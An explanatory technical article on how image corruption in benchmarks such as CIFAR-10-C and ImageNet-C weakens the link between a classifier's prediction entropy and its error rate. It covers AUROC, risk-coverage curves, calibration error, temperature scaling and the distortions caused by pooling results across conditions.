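# How image corruption weakens the link between prediction entropy and error

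## Prediction entropy, error and the severity levels of corrupted-image benchmarks

An image classifier sorts images into a fixed list of classes, such as "frog" or "lorry". Nearly all classifiers now in use are neural networks, which give every class a probability. Prediction entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is close to zero when one class takes almost all the probability and large when many classes share it. People who work with classifiers commonly treat low entropy as a sign that the predicted label is correct. Entropy appeals to them because images usually arrive without correct labels once a model is in use, so they can compute the entropy but not the error rate.

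How reliably low entropy indicates a correct prediction depends on the images. Networks learn mostly from clean photographs, and noise, blur, fog and heavy compression all make them err more often. Entropy would warn of these errors if it rose with them, but low entropy becomes misleading if the network keeps making confident predictions on images it misclassifies.

### From an image to an entropy

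For each of C classes the network first computes a score, z, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_C))

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability. Over n labelled images, the error rate is

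error rate = (number of images whose predicted class differs from the label) / n

and accuracy is one minus that. Prediction entropy is Shannon's formula applied to the probabilities for one image:

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_C ln p_C)

A class with probability zero adds nothing to the entropy, which is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Confidence, a simpler score from the same output, is the largest of the C probabilities.

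Of the three formulas, only the one for error includes the true label. Doubling the three scores above to 4, 2 and 0 lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 without changing the predicted class, so a wrong prediction stays wrong with roughly half the entropy. Swapping the highest probability with that of another class changes the predicted class but not the entropy. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) proves this for two classes, where entropy depends only on the size of the score and the predicted label depends on its sign. Any link between entropy and error is therefore an empirical fact about particular networks and images, and the definitions don't guarantee it.

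Entropy and confidence can rank predictions differently because only entropy depends on how the probability outside the top class is distributed. Suppose a network with ten classes outputs 0.55 and 0.45 for two classes on one image and zero for the other eight. The entropy is 0.69 nats. On a second image, it outputs 0.6 for one class and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over the other nine, which gives an entropy of 1.55. The second prediction looks safer by confidence (0.6 against 0.55) but much less safe by entropy. At a confidence of 0.6 with ten classes, the entropy can lie anywhere from 0.67 to 1.55. At a confidence of 0.99 the range shrinks to 0.06 to 0.08, so the two scores disagree mostly on predictions of middling confidence and nearly agree on very confident ones. With only two classes, they always rank images identically. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026),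 in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, accordingly treat them as two separate detectors of a classifier's errors.

Entropy reaches its maximum, ln C, when each of C classes has probability 1/C. The maximum is 2.30 nats for ten classes, 4.61 for a hundred and 6.91 for a thousand. An entropy of 2 is therefore close to a blind guess on a ten-class problem but fairly low on a thousand-class one, so raw entropies from datasets with different numbers of classes should not be plotted on one axis. The usual remedy is to divide entropy by ln C or to scale any cut-off with ln C. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, set an entropy cut-off at 0.4 ln C, which is about 0.92 nats for ten classes and would be 2.76 for a thousand. Dividing puts every dataset on a scale from 0 to 1, but equal values do not imply equal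 confidence across datasets. A confidence of 0.6, with the remaining probability spread evenly, gives a normalized entropy of 0.67 with ten classes and 0.50 with a thousand.

### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Most of the evidence on entropy under corruption comes from one family of benchmarks. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three types add noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), four add blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), four imitate weather or light (snow, frost, fog, brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each type has five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). A condition is one type at one severity,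 such as fog at severity 5, so ImageNet-C has 75 conditions. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same 15 types to two sets of 32×32-pixel images.

| Benchmark | Classes | Maximum entropy (nats) | Images per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 2.30 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 100 | 4.61 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 6.91 | 50,000 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning, and ask researchers not to train networks on the test corruptions. Researchers call the clean images that resemble the training set "source data" and the corrupted images that the network later processes "target data".

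Every corrupted image keeps the label of its clean original. In *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), the official data release, the same 10,000 test images recur at each severity, and a single label file serves all the corruption types. Because each corrupted image has a clean version, a change in error or entropy between the two comes from the corruption and not from a different choice of images. However, CIFAR-10-C holds 750,000 images under the 75 standard conditions but only 10,000 distinct scenes, so the conditions are not independent samples. Movahhedrad and colleagues kept all versions of an image together when they split their data, for a similar reason.

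Keeping an image's label after corrupting it also assumes that the object is still visible. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. No classifier could do much better than guess on such an image, and the ideal prediction would have high entropy. Some of the error at severity 5 comes from these images. They are a good test of whether entropy rises when it should, although errors on them are not evidence of a weak network.

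### Severity is not a common unit

The five severity levels run roughly from easy to hard within one corruption type, but they are a poor guide to difficulty across types. Movahhedrad and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 1,000 ImageNet validation images under all 15 corruption types at severities 1, 3 and 5. Its error rate was 24.7% for brightness at severity 1 and 93.0% for impulse noise at severity 5, but that gap reflects differences in both type and severity. An older result isolates the effect of type. For AlexNet, an early network that Hendrycks and Dietterich used as their baseline, the error rate averaged over all five severities was 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise.

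The ImageNet-C benchmark adjusts its scores for the unequal difficulty of corruption types. For each type, it adds up a network's error rates at the five severities and divides by AlexNet's total for the same type, then averages the results over types. The division makes error rates more comparable between types such as fog and brightness, but it doesn't adjust entropies, so a plot of mean entropy against severity still combines conditions of very different difficulty.

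*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence against replacing the severity number with a direct measure of image damage. For four of the original corruption types, the researchers measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher the closer an image's pixels are to those of the clean version, and the accuracy of several classifiers built on CLIP, a pretrained image encoder. The figures below are for ImageNet and one of those classifiers, which is right on 70% of clean images.

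| Corruption | PSNR at severity 1 (dB) | PSNR at severity 5 (dB) | Accuracy at severity 1 | Accuracy at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 29.0 | 24.7 | 58% | 24% |
| Gaussian noise | 24.5 | 13.4 | 54% | 5% |
| Motion blur | 23.7 | 18.0 | 57% | 14% |
| Fog | 14.4 | 12.2 | 56% | 28% |

The mildest fog changes the pixels more than the strongest JPEG compression does, yet the classifier is 56% accurate on the fog images and 24% accurate on the JPEG images. At severity 5, fog has the lowest PSNR of the four corruption types in the table and the highest accuracy. Evidently something other than the amount of pixel change determines how much a corruption lowers a classifier's accuracy. The four types lower this classifier's accuracy by about the same amount at severity 1, but their accuracies span 23 points at severity 5. The severity label is therefore least informative at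 the high end of the scale, where the question about entropy is most pressing.

Severity levels are not comparable between datasets either. Fog at severity 1 lowered the same kind of classifier's accuracy by 14 points on ImageNet but had no measurable effect on CIFAR-10, where the fog is also much thinner by PSNR (26.2 dB). On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found identical similarity scores and identical accuracy for motion blur at severities 3 and 4. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of the benchmark paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) warned that results on 32-pixel images do not predict robustness on larger ones.

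Averages over corruption types change more smoothly with severity. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested a WideResNet, another common network, on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. Its mean accuracy fell from 86.90% at severity 1 to 81.34%, 74.92%, 67.64% and 56.49% at severities 2 to 5. The last drop was about twice as large as the first. This curve fairly describes the benchmark as a whole, but a claim about when low entropy stops being trustworthy should be specific to a condition and dataset.

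### Two observations on CIFAR-100-C

Tent, a test-time adaptation method, led many researchers to adopt the link between entropy and error as a working assumption. Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on unlabelled test images while it is in use. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) wanted a quantity that a model could improve without labels, and they chose prediction entropy based on two plots made on CIFAR-100-C. The first showed that predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and the second showed that both entropy and loss rose with stronger corruption.

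The second plot concerns loss, which differs from error. The loss on an image is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class. If that probability drops from 0.9 to 0.55, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.60, but the prediction is still right. Wang and colleagues describe the rank correlation between entropy and loss as strong but give no coefficient. Elsewhere in the paper they report a coefficient of 0.22, but it relates the change in entropy to the change in loss after adaptation, with both divided by ln 100.

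Tent uses the first observation directly. For each batch of test images, it adjusts under 1% of the network's parameters to lower the average entropy of its predictions. This raises the probability of whichever class is already ranked first, which helps only if the top-ranked classes are mostly right, or if the confident, mostly correct predictions shift the doubtful ones towards the right class. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, explicitly state the assumption that lower entropy has to go with higher accuracy.

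Tent's results support that assumption only weakly, because most of the gain comes from a step that doesn't involve entropy. At severity 5, Tent cut the error of a 26-layer network on CIFAR-100-C from 67.2% to 37.3%. Part of the method is to recompute the averages and spreads that the network uses to normalize its internal signals, taking them from the corrupted images instead of the training set. This renormalizing alone brought the error down to 42.6%, so lowering the entropy accounts for the last 5.3 points. Entropy's share of the gain was smaller still in Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, where renormalizing raised accuracy from 56.49% to 79.56% and Tent reached 81.42%. They caution that their data do not firmly establish even that Tent ranks above renormalizing alone. The entropy step also works on a network that renormalizing has already improved, with an error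 in those tests of about 20% instead of 44%, so its success is weak evidence about the network's entropies before renormalizing.

Minimizing entropy can also increase error. On a shift from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, found that minimizing entropy improves accuracy over the first steps but degrades it after many. Nielen and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C fog at severity 5. Before adaptation, it labelled 25.5% of the images "geyser", when the true share was 0.2%. After entropy minimization, it gave 99.3% of them that label, and its predictions were nearly as confident as possible but almost all wrong.

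For the first observation, Wang and colleagues write that more confident predictions are "all-in-all more correct". This can be true even if low-entropy predictions are wrong half the time. It may also be partly due to pooling mild and severe conditions, because low-entropy predictions will come disproportionately from the mild ones, where errors are rare. Entropy could then track error across the pooled data but be a poor guide to which images are wrong within any single condition. Measures of ranking (AUROC) and of calibration can distinguish these possibilities. The hard case is the unadapted network at severity 5 on CIFAR-100-C, which classifies about one image in three correctly. The question there is whether low entropy still identifies those images and whether average entropy still keeps pace with the error rate.

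## Three senses in which entropy can track error

"Entropy tracks error" can mean that average entropy rises with the error rate as corruption gets more severe, or that wrong predictions have higher entropy than right ones at a given severity. People also stretch it to mean calibration, where predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Each claim needs its own measurement, and a good result on one guarantees little about the others. For example, average entropy can rise with the error rate even when a single image's entropy doesn't indicate whether its prediction is right. Entropy can also pick out every mistake at a given severity while its average stays flat as the error rate rises.

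### Across conditions: correlation

For each condition k, let H_k be the average entropy of its images and e_k the error rate on the same images. The Pearson correlation over all conditions is

r = Σ (H_k − H̄)(e_k − ē) / √[ Σ (H_k − H̄)² × Σ (e_k − ē)² ]

where H̄ and ē are the averages over conditions. It equals 1 when the points (H_k, e_k) lie on a rising straight line. Rank correlation puts the ranks of H_k and e_k into the same formula, so it equals 1 whenever the condition with the higher mean entropy always has the higher error, however curved the relation is.

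A correlation across conditions treats each condition as one point, however many images it contains, and doesn't measure how steep the slope is. Suppose that over five severities, mean entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.24 nats and error rises from 10% to 50%, both in equal steps. The correlation is exactly 1, but someone monitoring the entropy would see little change. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without the range of entropies.

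### Within a condition: AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

Inside one condition the severity is fixed, and the question is whether wrong predictions have higher entropy than correct ones. AUROC for errors compares every wrong prediction with every correct one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the wrong prediction has higher entropy + ½ × tied pairs) / (number wrong × number correct)

An AUROC of 1 means that every wrong prediction has higher entropy than every correct one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed AUROC as a standard measure for separating wrong predictions from correct ones, with confidence as the score. The paper also tested the divergence of the output from a uniform distribution. With C classes, this divergence equals ln C minus the entropy, so it separates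 wrong from correct predictions exactly as well as entropy does. Its AUROCs were close to those for confidence.

AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, which makes it convenient for comparing scores, but it does not show how often low-entropy predictions are wrong. Suppose AUROC is the same in two conditions, one with 10% error and one with 50%, and an entropy cut-off keeps 60% of the correct predictions and 10% of the wrong ones in both. Among the predictions kept, 1.8% are wrong in the easier condition and 14% in the harder one, which is about eight times the error rate.

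The risk-coverage curve captures this. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a classifier that may abstain, and plots its error rate against the share of images it answers. With entropy as the score and a cut-off τ,

coverage(τ) = (images with entropy ≤ τ) / (all images)

risk(τ) = (wrong predictions with entropy ≤ τ) / (images with entropy ≤ τ)

At full coverage, the risk is the ordinary error rate. With a useful score, the curve falls as coverage shrinks. The best possible curve depends on the accuracy a. A perfect ranking gives zero risk up to coverage a, and a risk of 1 − a/c at any larger coverage c (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*). The unadapted network has a 67.2% error rate on CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, so even if its entropies ranked the images perfectly, it could answer at most about a third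 of them without a mistake.

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, prefer AUROC to risk-coverage curves because a more accurate network has a lower curve even if its confidence scores are no better. This is a good reason for using AUROC to compare confidence scores, but a weaker one for using it to decide whether to trust a low-entropy prediction, because the user bears the risk of error whether it comes from an inaccurate network or from poor confidence scores.

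A single number can combine the two influences. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, divide the accepted errors by all images, not just the accepted ones, and average over every coverage. They object that the area under the usual risk-coverage curve gives too much weight to confident errors. For an error rate e, their average works out as

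e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC) + e²/2

Better ranking shrinks only the first term. At 50% error, the second term alone is 0.125, against 0.005 at 10% error.

### Calibration: ECE

Calibration concerns the values of the scores as well as their order. Entropy is not a probability of being right, so researchers define calibration through confidence: among predictions with confidence p, a share p should be correct. To measure departures from this, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort n predictions into M bins of similar confidence and compute

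ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m.

A poorly calibrated model can still rank its predictions well. Hendrycks and Gimpel's network for clean CIFAR-10 images averaged 80% confidence on the images it misclassified, yet its confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.93. Bernhardt and colleagues simulate two models that make the same predictions. The first model's confidence equals its true chance of being right, x, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second model's confidence is 0.9 + 0.1x, so it is never below 90%. Their ECEs are 0.02 and 0.45, but both have an AUROC of 0.82 because the second formula keeps the images in the same order.

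A well-calibrated classifier can also rank its predictions no better than chance. A classifier that assigns 50% confidence to every prediction and is right half the time has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

### Two cases that pull the measures apart

In Case A, a network is tested at five corruption severities and gives every image at the same severity the same entropy. From mildest to strongest, the entropies are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and the error rates are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The correlation between mean entropy and error across severities is exactly 1. Within each severity, however, the AUROC is 0.5 because all the entropies are tied, and the risk-coverage curve can't fall below the overall error rate. Entropy therefore tracks the severity perfectly but doesn't help choose which predictions to keep within it.

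Case B reverses this. At both severities, 100 images have the same 100 distinct entropies. The wrong predictions have the ten highest entropies at the mild severity and the fifty highest at the strong one, so the AUROC is 1 at each. Mean entropy stays the same while error rises from 10% to 50%, so the correlation between them is undefined (the formula divides zero by zero). A cut-off that accepts the 90 lowest entropies lets through no mistakes at the mild severity and 40 at the strong one. Accuracy estimators that rely on a fixed threshold fail here for the same reason. Someone who knew the error rate could move the cut-off and avoid every mistake, but no one could tell from the entropies alone that it needs moving.

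Real networks fall between these extremes, but the extremes show that individual low-entropy predictions can be unreliable even when the correlation across severities is high, and that one cut-off may not suit all severities even when AUROC is high at each.

### What temperature scaling can repair

The usual remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling. It divides all of a network's scores by one positive constant T, the temperature, before the softmax, so that z_c / T takes the place of z_c in the formula for p_c. Doubling the scores, as in the earlier three-class example, is the same as setting T to 0.5. A temperature above 1 softens the probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give the exact effect in terms of β = 1/T:

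dH/dβ = −β × Var(z)

Here Var(z) is the variance of the scores, weighted by the network's current class probabilities. It is never negative, so raising the temperature raises the entropy of every prediction, except one that already gives all classes equal probability. The predicted class doesn't change, so the error rate stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that no other linear rescaling of the scores always preserves the predicted class.

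Practitioners choose T to minimize the average loss on labelled images held back from training. At that minimum, the network's average entropy on those images equals its average loss. Using temperature scaling, which fits only this one constant, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.6% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10.

Temperature scaling assumes that the images used for fitting and those used later come from the same distribution, and corruption breaks that assumption. In Case A, with ten classes and the leftover probability spread evenly, the entropies of 0.2 at the mild severity and 1.0 at the strong one correspond to confidences of 97% and 78%, while the accuracies are 90% and 50%. A temperature of 1.29 lowers confidence at the mild severity to 90%, which matches the accuracy. At the strong severity, the same temperature lowers confidence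 only to 62%, and matching the 50% accuracy would take a temperature of 1.58. In Case B, the entropies are the same at both severities. If the class probabilities are also the same, any temperature gives both severities the same average confidence, so a network calibrated perfectly at the mild severity would have an ECE of at least 40 points at the strong one.

Tests on CIFAR-100-C agree with the arithmetic. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) finds that calibration error rises steadily with corruption severity for every method tested, including ordinary temperature scaling, and that the standard methods do especially badly on severe noise. These methods often still improve on the uncalibrated network, so a temperature fitted on clean images can help even though it doesn't solve the problem.

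Temperature scaling does little for ranking. In Case A it cannot change the ranking, because images with identical probabilities keep identical probabilities at any temperature. Bernhardt and colleagues write that it never affects a score's ability to find errors, which is strictly true only with two classes. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a counterexample with four. One image has probabilities 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and another has 0.40 for one class and 0.20 for each of the rest. The first image starts with the higher confidence, but at a temperature of 0.3 its confidence is 0.59 and the second image's is 0.77. Sharpening raises the second image's confidence more because its other classes are all much less probable than its top class. The entropy order also reverses, though not yet at 0.3. The first image starts with the lower entropy, but at a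 temperature of 0.2 its entropy is 0.65 and the second image's is 0.39.

Such swaps matter little in practice. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests of three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left the distance from the ideal risk-coverage curve largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks reduced that distance more, because it adds new information about each image. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical image encoders, temperature scaling and similar methods cut ECE by 54–77% in six tests while AUROC moved by about 0.001, although AUROC there measures how well the encoders separate diagnoses, not how well they separate correct predictions from errors. When the benchmark's images were corrupted, losses in calibration and in AUROC were only moderately correlated (r = 0.63 over 43 settings), so neither reliably indicated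 the other.

### The pooling problem

Researchers often compute one AUROC over a benchmark with all corruption types and severities mixed. This pooled AUROC rises when a score separates hard conditions from easy ones, as well as when it finds the errors within each. For example, pooling equal numbers of images from the two original severities of Case A gives an AUROC of 0.74, even though entropy is useless for finding errors within either one.

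The pooled figure breaks down exactly. Let AUROC_gh be the chance that a wrong prediction from condition g has higher entropy than a correct one from condition h, with ties counted half. Then

pooled AUROC = Σ_g Σ_h w_gh × AUROC_gh

w_gh = (wrong in g × correct in h) / (all wrong × all correct)

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, derived this decomposition to study risk scores for groups of people. One of their models predicted reoffending about equally well within two racial groups (0.74 and 0.70), while the two cross-group terms were 0.60 and 0.81. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, state it in the counts used above. With 100 images per severity, the two cases have 60 wrong and 140 correct predictions, which make 8,400 pairs:

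| Wrong prediction from | Correct prediction from | Pairs | AUROC, Case A | AUROC, Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Mild | 900 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mild | Strong | 500 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong | Mild | 4,500 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Strong | Strong | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pooled | Pooled | 8,400 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

More than half of the pairs compare a wrong prediction at the strong severity with a correct one at the mild severity. In case A, entropy ranks all of these pairs correctly only because it is higher at the strong severity. In case B, it misranks some of them, so pooling lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.90. A pooled AUROC can therefore overstate or understate how well entropy ranks errors within each condition. Here it orders the two cases correctly, but its value is wrong for both.

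Comparisons within a condition count for less in a pooled AUROC as the number of conditions grows. With K conditions of equal size, they make up at most 1/K of all pairs, or 1.3% for the 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. The distortion is usually smaller than this figure suggests, because many of the remaining pairs come from conditions of similar difficulty and behave much like within-condition pairs. But we can't determine the size of the distortion from the pooled AUROC alone.

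Pooling can reverse a comparison between two scores. Movahhedrad and colleagues construct a score that perfectly separates errors from correct predictions within each group but orders the groups arbitrarily. If half the predictions in every group are wrong, its pooled AUROC over K equally common groups is ½ + 1/(2K), or 0.67 for three groups. A second score with an AUROC of 0.71 everywhere is worse within every group and on every mixture of two groups, but better on the equal mixture of all three.

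They checked for such reversals among real scores, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Comparing entropy, confidence and two other scores in pairs at three severities gave 18 comparisons. When they grouped the corruptions into noise, blur, weather and digital, one score did better in all four groups in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and on held-out images it kept its lead for every mixture of the groups. When they treated the 15 corruption types as separate groups, one score did better in every group in 14 comparisons. Ten of these leads held for every mixture, three remained unresolved, and one, which involved neither entropy nor confidence, reversed by at least 0.05 at severity 5. Pooling therefore seems fairly unlikely to change whether entropy or confidence looks better, at least for this network. However, the audit only tested which score is better, and pooling can inflate the AUROC of both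 at once.

Pooling images across severities can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a network is 70% confident in every prediction, but is right on 90% of mildly corrupted images and 50% of strongly corrupted ones. Its ECE is 20 percentage points at each severity. Over equal numbers of both, its accuracy is 70%, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is zero.

The simplest safeguard for ranking is to compute AUROC separately in each condition and then average. Medical statisticians recommend the same for trials run at several hospitals, and *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) assesses a marker within each centre before summarizing. However, the average only measures how well entropy ranks errors within a condition. A camera that applies one entropy cut-off in all weather also compares foggy images with clear ones, so the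 pooled AUROC is the relevant figure for that use, provided that the mix of test conditions resembles what the camera will meet. An equal mix of 15 corruption types at five severities probably doesn't resemble the conditions a camera will meet.

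## Average entropy and average error as severity rises

As corruption gets more severe, a classifier's average entropy and error rate usually rise together. In *Adaptive Cascading Network for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen, Qiao and Peng (2024) plotted both on CIFAR-10-C and found that each rises with severity. They conclude that entropy can measure how far the test images lie from the training images. However, their network adapts at test time by minimizing entropy, so the method had already lowered the entropies they plotted. Five severities also give little evidence of how strong the link is, because any two steadily rising curves have a rank correlation of 1.

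Nguyen and colleagues also found that entropy and error fall together as their network adapts to more images. Tent did far worse in the same paper. It adapted in small batches to a sequence of 135 gradually changing conditions. At the end, its average accuracy over them was 11.4%, barely better than guessing among ten classes.

Neither Nguyen et al. nor Wang et al. report a correlation between average entropy and error over all 75 conditions. That correlation would be more informative than a curve with five points.

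### Severity alone can produce a correlation

Even a high correlation over 75 conditions would need careful reading. The experimenter sets the severity, and raising it tends to raise both entropy and error, so the two will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose a network produces these averages on two types of corruption:

| Severity | Entropy, noise | Error, noise | Entropy, blur | Error, blur |
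|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 5% | 0.1 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 15% | 0.3 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 25% | 0.5 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 35% | 0.7 | 45% |
| 5 | 1.1 | 45% | 0.9 | 55% |

Average entropy and average error have a correlation of 0.78 across the ten conditions. But at every severity, blur has lower entropy and higher error than the other corruption, so using entropy to predict which corruption causes more error at a given severity would always give the wrong answer.

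When every severity has the same number of conditions, the overall correlation splits exactly into two parts:

r = √(a_H × a_e) × r_between + √((1 − a_H) × (1 − a_e)) × r_within

Here a_H and a_e are the shares of the variance in entropy and in error that come from differences between severity levels. r_between is the correlation between average entropy and average error across the five severity levels, and r_within is the correlation after subtracting each severity's averages from the values for its conditions. In the example, both shares are 8/9, r_between is 1 and r_within is −1, so the overall correlation is 8/9 − 1/9 = 0.78.

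In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026) ran this kind of check on a different quantity, which they call drift. They passed each corrupted image and its clean original through a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. At every layer, they measured how far the corrupted image's internal representation lay from the clean one, relative to the average length of the clean representations. They averaged these distances over images and layers to get one drift value per condition, then compared it with the error rate on the same images.

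| Correlation of drift with error | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 conditions | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| The 15 types at a single severity | 0.59 to 0.71 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| After subtracting severity averages | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 95% interval for the row above | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.19 to 0.77 |

Drift therefore still correlates with error when severity is held fixed, though the correlation drops more on ImageNet-C. If the severity averages lie on a straight line and severity explains the same share of the variance in drift as in error, that share is about 27% on CIFAR-100-C and 53% on ImageNet-C by the formula above. So severity contributes more to the raw correlation on ImageNet-C, which is the higher of the two.

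The intervals are wide because Sabour and colleagues resampled whole corruption types, keeping the five severities of each type together. The severities of one type resemble each other, so the 75 conditions amount to far fewer independent observations. Treating them as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of about 0.47 to 0.75 on CIFAR-100-C.

Someone could repeat the whole analysis for entropy using only the average entropy and error rate of each condition. Which correlation matters depends on the use. Controlling for severity removes variation that a monitoring system would legitimately use if, for example, fog thickens and thins over the day. The correlation that controls for severity is the better guide when the kind of corruption changes, such as from fog to a dirty lens.

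The ViT's internal representations drift further under the corruptions that cause more errors, but drift can't replace entropy in use because measuring it requires a clean copy of every image. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that encoders, including several pretrained on satellite images, differ greatly in how their output probabilities respond to drift. Encoders whose representations changed less under corruption tended to have a weaker link between drift and confidence (a rank correlation of 0.62). Four of the most rigid satellite encoders were also highly overconfident, but another fairly rigid encoder, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all, so rigidity alone isn't enough to cause overconfidence.

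### Whether entropy rises enough

As corruption becomes more severe, average entropy can correlate perfectly with average error and still rise far too little. The average loss indicates how much entropy should rise, because the two are equal if all of the network's class probabilities are accurate. If the average loss is higher, the network is overconfident in the sense that raising the temperature slightly would reduce the loss.

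Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of how corruption affects such probabilities. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested both on 16 corruption types at five severities. They compared the plain network with temperature scaling, dropout (averaging many runs of one network with random units switched off) and ensembles, which average the outputs of ten separately trained networks. They also tested variational inference, which learns a distribution over the network's weights instead of single values, and versions of variational inference and dropout that need less computation because they affect only the last layer.

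Accuracy and calibration both got worse with severity for every method. Ovadia and colleagues show the severities in box plots and tabulate the ECE over all 80 corrupted datasets together:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
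| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

A quarter of the datasets have an expected calibration error (ECE) above the upper quartile. Most of these datasets are severely corrupted, since ECE rises with severity, but the upper-quartile figures are not averages for severity 5.

On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 datasets, the plain network's average loss was about 2.36 or higher. Entropy with ten classes can't exceed 2.30, so the network's average entropy was below its average loss on those datasets. It would have had a lower loss there if it had ignored the images and given every class a probability of 10%. The upper quartile of the loss fell to 1.69 with temperature scaling and 1.54 with the ensemble.

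### Newer networks often start out underconfident

These results come from small or older convolutional networks, and later architectures behave differently. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared 180 networks from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). ECE still generally rose with severity on ImageNet-C, but it rose more slowly for ViTs and for MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions, than for the other families. This remained true after temperature scaling on clean images. For some families, calibration worsened so slowly that they consider the fall in accuracy the more important practical problem.

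They found no sign that more training data explains the difference. They pretrained one ResNet-based model on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and its ECE on clean images after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. Larger models within a family were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated under shift.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six networks on 19 corruption types at five severities. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose with severity for ResNet, ViT and Swin, as in the earlier studies, but fell for the newer ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. These three newer networks are underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt, for example, has an ECE of 9.4% at 86.2% accuracy, compared with 3.8% at 81.8% accuracy for ViT.

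ECE can fall even when corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence. For example, if a network is 86% accurate on clean images with an average confidence of 77%, and severe corruption reduces both to 50%, the gap closes even though accuracy has fallen by 36 points and confidence by only 27. Hekler and colleagues found that corruption generally raises confidence relative to accuracy in all six networks. The shift is large in the older networks, which go from overconfident to extremely overconfident. It is small in the newer ones, where much of it only offsets their initial underconfidence. ConvNeXt remains underconfident even under severe corruption.

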